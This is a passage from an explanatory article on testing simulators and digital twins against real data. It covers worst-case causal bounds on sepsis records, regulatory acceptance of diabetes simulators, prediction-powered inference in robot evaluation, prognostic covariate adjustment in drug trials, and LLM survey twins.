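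The restriction is hard to apply because blood pressure in the third hour depends on the earlier doses. If a patient's treatment departed from the sequence in the second hour, nobody knows what the third-hour reading would have been under the sequence. Cornish and colleagues therefore check each patient's readings only up to the departure. If those readings were in the chosen range, the patient stays in the calculation, with the worst possible value as the final outcome. The researchers prove that the resulting bounds still contain the true average, and that nobody can narrow them without adding assumptions.

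A real test also has to allow for chance, because both the bound and the twin's average come from a limited number of cases. The method rejects the twin only if the confidence interval for its average lies entirely outside the interval for the bound. In the example, with 1,000 patients and 1,000 simulated runs, the lower bound of 18% could really be as low as 13.7%, while the twin's 10% could be as high as 14.3%. The intervals overlap, so the test doesn't reject the twin. With 2,000 of each, the figures are 15.0% and 13.0%, and it does. (These figures use the same cautious formula as the paper, Hoeffding's inequality, for a single test at the 5% level.)

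### A physiology simulator and 11,677 patients

Cornish and colleagues tried the method on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source program that simulates the human body. Its developers had checked it against values from the medical literature and expert opinion. The researchers compared it with the records of 11,677 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, using hourly readings from the first four hours of intensive care. They used 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, as in the sepsis simulator described earlier.

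They used 5% of the patients to decide which predictions to test and kept the rest for the tests themselves. This prevented them from choosing a test because they had already seen Pulse fail it. They tested 1,442 hypotheses about 14 physiological quantities, using 26,115 simulations. They also corrected for the number of tests, since so many would otherwise produce some rejections by chance.

Pulse failed at least one test for 10 of the 14 quantities. The table shows the four with the most rejections, along with the results from Manski's original bounds, which can't use readings after the first dose.

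| Quantity | Rejected, new bounds | Rejected, Manski's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Blood chloride | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Blood sodium | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Blood potassium | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |

Pulse consistently underestimated chloride and skin temperature and overestimated sodium and glucose. A developer could use this to decide which parts of the program to fix, and a doctor could give less weight to those outputs. The quantities with no rejections may still be wrong, because the test only detects errors large enough to take the prediction outside the bounds.

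The study also shows that simply comparing predictions with the records can mislead. In one group of patients, Pulse's predictions for bicarbonate, a measure of the blood's acid balance, were fairly close to the recorded average, but the test rejected one of them. In another group, the predictions were further from the average and the test rejected none. This can happen because the bounds depend on what share of patients received the treatment. If 95% received it and 30% of those died, the bounds are 28.5% and 33.5%, so a predicted death rate of 36% fails. If 60% received it and the death rate among them was the same, even a prediction of 45% passes.

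The tests looked only four hours ahead and covered vital signs and blood chemistry rather than survival. The researchers chose the patient groups ad hoc and would want to automate that step for larger studies. The method also depends on future patients responding as past ones did. If a new strain of infection changes that response, a twin that passed every test on the old records may no longer predict accurately.

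### What the test misses in a learned simulator

Worst-case bounds are more useful for finding faults in a hand-written simulator like Pulse than in one fitted to the same records. Suppose a learned simulator has correctly learned that 30% of treated patients die. It will predict a 30% death rate if everyone is treated, and that figure always lies within the bounds because the untreated patients might also have died at that rate if treated. For the same reason, a simulator that perfectly reproduced the records at every step would also pass the tests for longer sequences.

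In the earlier drug example, half the patients received the drug and 34% of those died, so the death rate if everyone were treated must be between 17% and 67%. The simulator that left out severity predicts 34% and the true rate is 25%, both well inside that range. The test therefore cannot detect the fault that led the policy to treat no one. It is still worth running because it can detect a learned simulator that fits the records badly or drifts over a long rollout.

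The test is useless for an action that nobody has tried. If no user has seen the new ranking, the bounds on six-month retention are 0% and 100%, so every forecast passes.

Additional assumptions narrow the bounds. If doctors gave the treatment in the first example to the sicker patients, it may be reasonable to assume that the untreated patients would have died no more often with it than the treated ones did. If that assumption holds, the upper bound falls from 58% to 30%, and the twin that predicts 40% is wrong too. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) aims to make such calculations easier with a single model that takes a dataset, along with any prior knowledge such as a diagram of causes, and returns the range of answers consistent with them. The model's guarantee applies only as the dataset grows without limit, so its range for a few thousand patients could be wrong.

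A randomised trial would allow much stronger tests, but it still could not check all of a twin's predictions. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) proposes sorting these predictions by whether data can test them. The twin simulates each person both with and without the treatment. A trial can show whether the simulated outcomes match the real ones in each group, but not how many people the treatment saves and how many it harms, because different answers fit the same death rates, as in the earlier drug example. Under Laudy's framework, the twin's user must state the assumptions behind any such number.

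### When a regulator accepts a simulator

Regulators have approved some simulators for one stated purpose without proof that they are correct in general. The best-known example is UVA/Padova, a type 1 diabetes simulator built at the universities of Virginia and Padua. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An "artificial pancreas" automatically adjusts an insulin pump based on readings from a glucose sensor, and an error in its control program can be fatal.

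In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a diabetes simulator as a substitute for animal trials of programs that control insulin doses. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues describe its use in *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (2009). The simulator contains 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, with equations for how meals and insulin affect their glucose. A developer can test a program on all 300 before trying it on any person or animal.

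The simulator helped decide which programs were safe enough to try on people under close supervision, where staff could see within hours if glucose moved unexpectedly. Its designers kept improving it for years afterwards, and a 2018 paper by Visentin and colleagues describes its extension from a single meal to a single day. The earlier, incomplete simulator was acceptable because it was used only for screening and a quick real test followed. The case is weaker support for a simulator of kidney damage over twenty years, where no quick test could follow. It is also weaker support for a neural network, since UVA/Padova consists of physiological equations whose parameters came from measurements on people.

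Under the FDA's 2023 guidance on the credibility of computer models in applications for medical devices, a developer first states the question that the model will help answer and exactly how it will be used. The developer then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Higher risk calls for stronger evidence. A ranking simulator that only selects candidates for a live test would therefore need less evidence than one that replaces the test.

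That guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms and excludes stand-alone machine learning models. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI models that support decisions about drugs. There too, it asks developers to define the model's use and match the evidence to the risk. Such frameworks organise the evidence but leave much of the testing to the developer. Cornish and colleagues make a similar point about V&V40, a 2018 engineering standard that takes the same risk-based approach. They see a large gap between such guidelines and a test someone can run, and offer their method to fill part of it.

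Medical reviewers ask for more evidence when a simulator will guide treatment. Fan and colleagues call for prospective studies, in which researchers fix the model before following new patients at several hospitals. These studies provide the missing outcomes, but they require the wait that the simulator was meant to avoid.

### Proofs that depend on a world model

Some AI safety researchers want to go beyond testing and prove that a system is safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a world model, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets that statement within the model. The proof does not cover effects that the model leaves out. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can model the physical world, especially biology, accurately enough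 for such proofs to give strong guarantees against the most serious threats. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) defends the approach, arguing that a useful model can be specific to one task and need not cover everything. A model can also be made cautious by allowing for a range of possible effects. A treatment rule proved safe for every death rate between 18% and 58% would be safe at the true rate, even if nobody knew that rate. But many useful actions would fail such a cautious proof, and for an action that nobody has tried, the records alone would leave the full range of possible death rates, from 0% to 100%.

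## Combining a few real outcomes with many simulated ones

People who have a small number of real outcomes can use a simulator to make their estimate more precise without assuming it is accurate. They simulate the cases whose real outcomes they know, measure the simulator's average error on those cases, and use that error to correct a much larger set of simulations.

Suppose a warehouse wants to know what share of its products a robot can pick up. The robot tries 100 randomly chosen products and succeeds with 60% of them. A simulator predicts 70% for the same 100 products and 74% for 10,000 others. The simulator's prediction for the 100 products is 10 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for all products is $74 - 10 = 64\%$. This is higher than the real figure of 60% because the 100 products were probably slightly harder than usual, as the simulator predicted a lower success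 rate for them than for the others.

With $Y_i$ as the real outcome and $\hat Y_i$ as the simulated outcome of case $i$, $n$ cases that have both, and $N$ further cases that have only a simulated one, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat Y_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-\hat Y_i\big)$$

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*. It is closely related to an older technique called *control variates*, in which a statistician adjusts an average using a second, correlated quantity whose average is known accurately.

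If the simulator is 10 points too high for every product, the first term is 10 points too high, the second is 10 points too low, and the error cancels. Errors that vary between products also cancel on average. Over many random samples, the first term averages to the simulator's mean and the second to the real mean minus the simulator's mean, so their sum averages to the real mean. This would be true even if the simulator produced random numbers. The method only requires that the real cases are a random sample of the population that the simulations cover.

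### How much precision the simulator adds

A useless simulator doesn't bias the estimate, but it does add noise. The remedy is to multiply every simulated outcome by a weight $\lambda$, which can be small when the simulator is poor. With very many simulated cases, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-\lambda\hat Y)}{n}, \qquad\text{and the best weight reduces it to}\qquad \frac{\sigma^2\,(1-r^2)}{n}$$

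Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the real outcomes, and $r$ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes, case by case. Real outcomes alone would give a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, so the simulator makes each real outcome worth $1/(1-r^2)$ outcomes:

| Correlation $r$ | Worth of each real outcome | Real cases needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 960 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 750 |
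| 0.8 | 2.78 | 360 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 98 |

The gain is smaller when simulated cases are scarce. With $r = 0.8$ and one extra simulated case per real one, each real outcome is as informative as 1.47 real outcomes would be without simulation.

A badly chosen weight can make the estimate worse than one made without the simulator. If real and simulated outcomes have equal variance and a correlation of 0.2, a weight of 1 increases the estimate's variance by 60%. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the best weight from the same small real sample, which reduces the gain.

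We can't infer this $r$ from a high correlation across policies. If a simulator matches every policy's success rate but picks at random which attempts succeed, its correlation across policies is 1, but $r$ is 0 for each policy and the simulator adds no precision. The strong correlation in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* was across policies. That simulator's success rates were too low, but this wouldn't matter here because the correction removes an average error.

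### Testing a robot on 60 objects

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a robot arm. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. The first policy they tested had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and they wanted to know how well it handled other objects. They scored each real attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp, and averaged the scores from five attempts per object. They also ran 100 attempts per object in a physics simulator, slightly varying the starting positions.

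They then repeatedly drew 60 of the objects as the real sample and added up to 700 simulated objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores was about 0.7. The average width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 with real trials alone to 0.16. The method needed just over 25% fewer real trials than it would have taken to reach that width without the simulator.

The table above would suggest a saving of nearly half for that correlation. Part of the difference probably comes from the researchers' intervals, which are valid for any sample size and tend to be wider than those based on a large-sample approximation. They had good reason to use these intervals, because in a test where one lighting setting of the simulator stood in for reality, the narrower 90% intervals from a control-variate method seemed to miss the true average more often as the number of simulations grew.

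The second policy was π0, a general-purpose robot model, which the researchers had trained further to put objects in a box. With four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by about 20%. When they left out the fourth and hardest position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the simulator gave no benefit. The policy's average score on the remaining three positions was 0.98 in reality and 0.93 in simulation, so the simulator was nearly right on average. But the real scores now varied little, and the simulator did not predict which trials would be the rare failures. The researchers gave the simulator full weight, and the difference between real and simulated scores had twice the variance of the real scores alone.

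The extra simulated objects came from public collections of 3D models instead of the set of 120. The researchers removed types of object that had no real counterpart, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. Using objects from a different source weakens the guarantee. In the experiment with four positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 on the objects in the real set and 0.77 on the extra ones, so the corrected estimate is about 0.78, while the real trials averaged 0.83. If the extra objects are harder, the corrected estimate is precise but applies to a different set of objects.

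### Predicted outcomes in drug trials

A randomised drug trial can use simulated outcomes without adding simulated patients. Before the trial, a model learns from past patients' data to predict how someone would fare without the new drug. It then makes this prediction, called a *prognostic score*, for every participant, using only pre-treatment information. The company Unlearn markets such predictions as digital twins and calls the statistical method *prognostic covariate adjustment* (PROCOVA).

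Suppose patients on an Alzheimer's drug lose 4.0 points on a memory test and patients on placebo lose 6.0, so the drug's apparent benefit is 2.0 points. The model had predicted that, without the drug, the drug group would lose 5.0 points and the placebo group 5.5. The drug group was therefore already likely to decline less, by chance. If a one-point difference in predicted loss corresponds to a one-point difference in actual loss, this imbalance accounts for 0.5 points of the apparent benefit, and the adjusted benefit is 1.5. The analyst estimates that relation from the trial itself, so in a reasonably large trial the result is not biased even if the model's predictions are all too high or unrelated to the outcome.

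Schuler, Walsh and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment*, show that the required number of patients falls by a fraction of about $r^2$ when the two groups are equal in size. All five authors worked for Unlearn. They also simulated 10,000 trials with 500 patients each. When the past patients resembled those in the trial, adding the score to an ordinary adjustment for patients' characteristics cut the average squared error from 0.051 to 0.017. When the past patients were too different for the model to predict well, the error barely changed, from 0.050 to 0.049.

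The gain was much smaller on real data. Schuler and colleagues reanalysed an 18-month trial of an omega-3 supplement in 402 people with Alzheimer's disease, using prognostic scores from a model trained on 6,919 earlier patients. The 95% margin of error for the change in a cognitive test score was 2.02 points with no adjustment, 1.72 with an ordinary adjustment for 37 characteristics, and 1.69 with both that adjustment and the prognostic score. Most of the gain therefore came from the ordinary adjustment. But few trials adjust for 37 characteristics, and a single score is easier to use.

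Schuler and colleagues also calculated that a trial planned with the score would have needed 321 patients instead of 402, a 20% reduction. The score's correlation with the outcome in past data was 0.44. But one part of the cognitive test, taken at the start, had a correlation of 0.39, which by the same formula would reduce the number of patients needed by about 15% without any model.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepts the method for the main analysis of later-stage (phase 2 and 3) drug trials when the outcome is a continuous measurement, such as a test score. According to EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022), the risk of wrongly declaring a drug effective does not depend on how well the model predicts. EMA did not approve a procedure for building the model. It warns that a complex model may look more accurate on its training data than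 it will be in a new trial, which could leave the trial with too few patients. The trial must also have enough patients for its other purposes. EMA treats PROCOVA as one of several acceptable options and, in its reply to public comments, agreed that researchers had used the same steps before.

The FDA's position is similar. Unlearn reports that the agency declined to review PROCOVA in a pilot programme for new drug-development methods because its guidance on adjusting for patients' characteristics already covers the method. The FDA published the final version of that guidance in May 2023 (Eglovitch, 2023, *FDA finalizes guidance on adjusting for covariates in randomized trials*). Unlearn quotes a passage in which the FDA advises that earlier studies may be useful for building prognostic indices. Both regulators can accept the calculation without judging whether the digital twin is accurate,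 because randomisation protects the result.

### Digital twins and the missing tenth of a study

For the digital twins of survey respondents described earlier, an average correlation of 0.20 with people's answers would make each real answer worth only 1.04 real answers without the twins. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) call twins *statistically substitutable* if a study with fewer real people, plus the twins' answers, is at least as precise as the full study and still valid. The standard applies to one question at a time, so twins might meet it for one experiment but not another.

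Wang and colleagues used the twins built from the 500-question survey and 12 classic two-condition experiments from the same project. People and twins may both answer differently under the two conditions, which raises the overall correlation even if the twins don't predict how individuals differ. The researchers therefore subtracted each condition's average before computing the correlation. The median correlation was then 0.028, and ten of the experiments had correlations below 0.10. The highest was 0.26, which could reduce the variance by at most 6.7%.

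The twins' average behaviour was a poor guide to their usefulness. In an experiment on how the framing of a choice affects people, the effect was similar in people (0.76 standard deviations) and twins (0.94), but the correlation between their responses was 0.003, so the twins could not replace any respondents. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the twins' average effect had the wrong sign.

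The researchers then tested whether twins could make up for missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned number. A study with a share $f$ of its participants can recover its full precision only if the correlation $r$ satisfies $r^2 > 1 - f$. For $f = 0.9$, the correlation must be above about 0.32. Just above this threshold, a study needs very many twins. A study with 900 of 1,000 people would need 1,500 additional twins at a correlation of 0.40, but about 10,000 at 0.33. In 500 repetitions for each of the 12 experiments at their actual sizes, the twins never made up for the missing 10%.

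Wang and colleagues also tested six language models on a more favourable case, where a respondent's party was directly relevant. American Democrats and Republicans estimated how negatively the other party viewed them. The highest average correlation was 0.22, and the variance fell by at most 6.9% even when the weight came from the full set of real answers. Newer models generally matched the average human results better, but neither newer models nor longer descriptions of each person reliably raised the correlation.

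These results cover one set of existing twins and one political topic, so better twins may help more. But they show that correcting a model's error does not necessarily reduce the number of real measurements needed. In the political study, correcting one model's estimates with 500 real answers reduced their average error from 47 points to 3.5. Most of that improvement came from the real answers, which would have given a good estimate on their own.

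### Waiting time and new policies

The method reduces the number of real outcomes needed, but each outcome still takes just as long to observe. If an Alzheimer's trial recruits 20 patients a month, 402 patients take about 20 months to enrol, and the last one needs another 18 months of follow-up. With 321 patients, enrolment takes about 16 months, so the whole trial shortens from about 38 months to 34. An online service that can enrol a million users in a day would save almost no time. The method is most valuable where participants are rare or expensive, or where the treatment may harm them.

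Researchers also can't avoid the wait by using whichever outcomes arrive first, because these are not a random sample. One year into a study of five-year survival, the only patients with known outcomes are those who have died. Suppose the simulator predicts an average survival rate of 70% for all patients and 50% for those who died. Actual survival in the second group is 0%, so the corrected estimate would be $70 + (0 - 50) = 20\%$, even if the simulator's 70% was exactly right.

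The correction also applies only to the population and policy that produced the real outcomes. Wang and colleagues applied corrections learned from one group of partisans to the twins of another group, but could not check the result because they had no real answers from the second group.

Changing the policy causes the same problem. Suppose six-month retention under the old ranking is 60% and the simulator predicts 65%. It predicts 70% for the new ranking, so the company subtracts the same 5 points, expects 65%, and launches. If the new ranking reduces users' trust, which the old one did not, and the simulator misses the resulting 8-point loss, real retention will be 57%, lower than before. More simulations would narrow the interval around 65% without moving it towards 57%. To correct the estimate, the company needs real six-month outcomes from a random group of users who have the new ranking.
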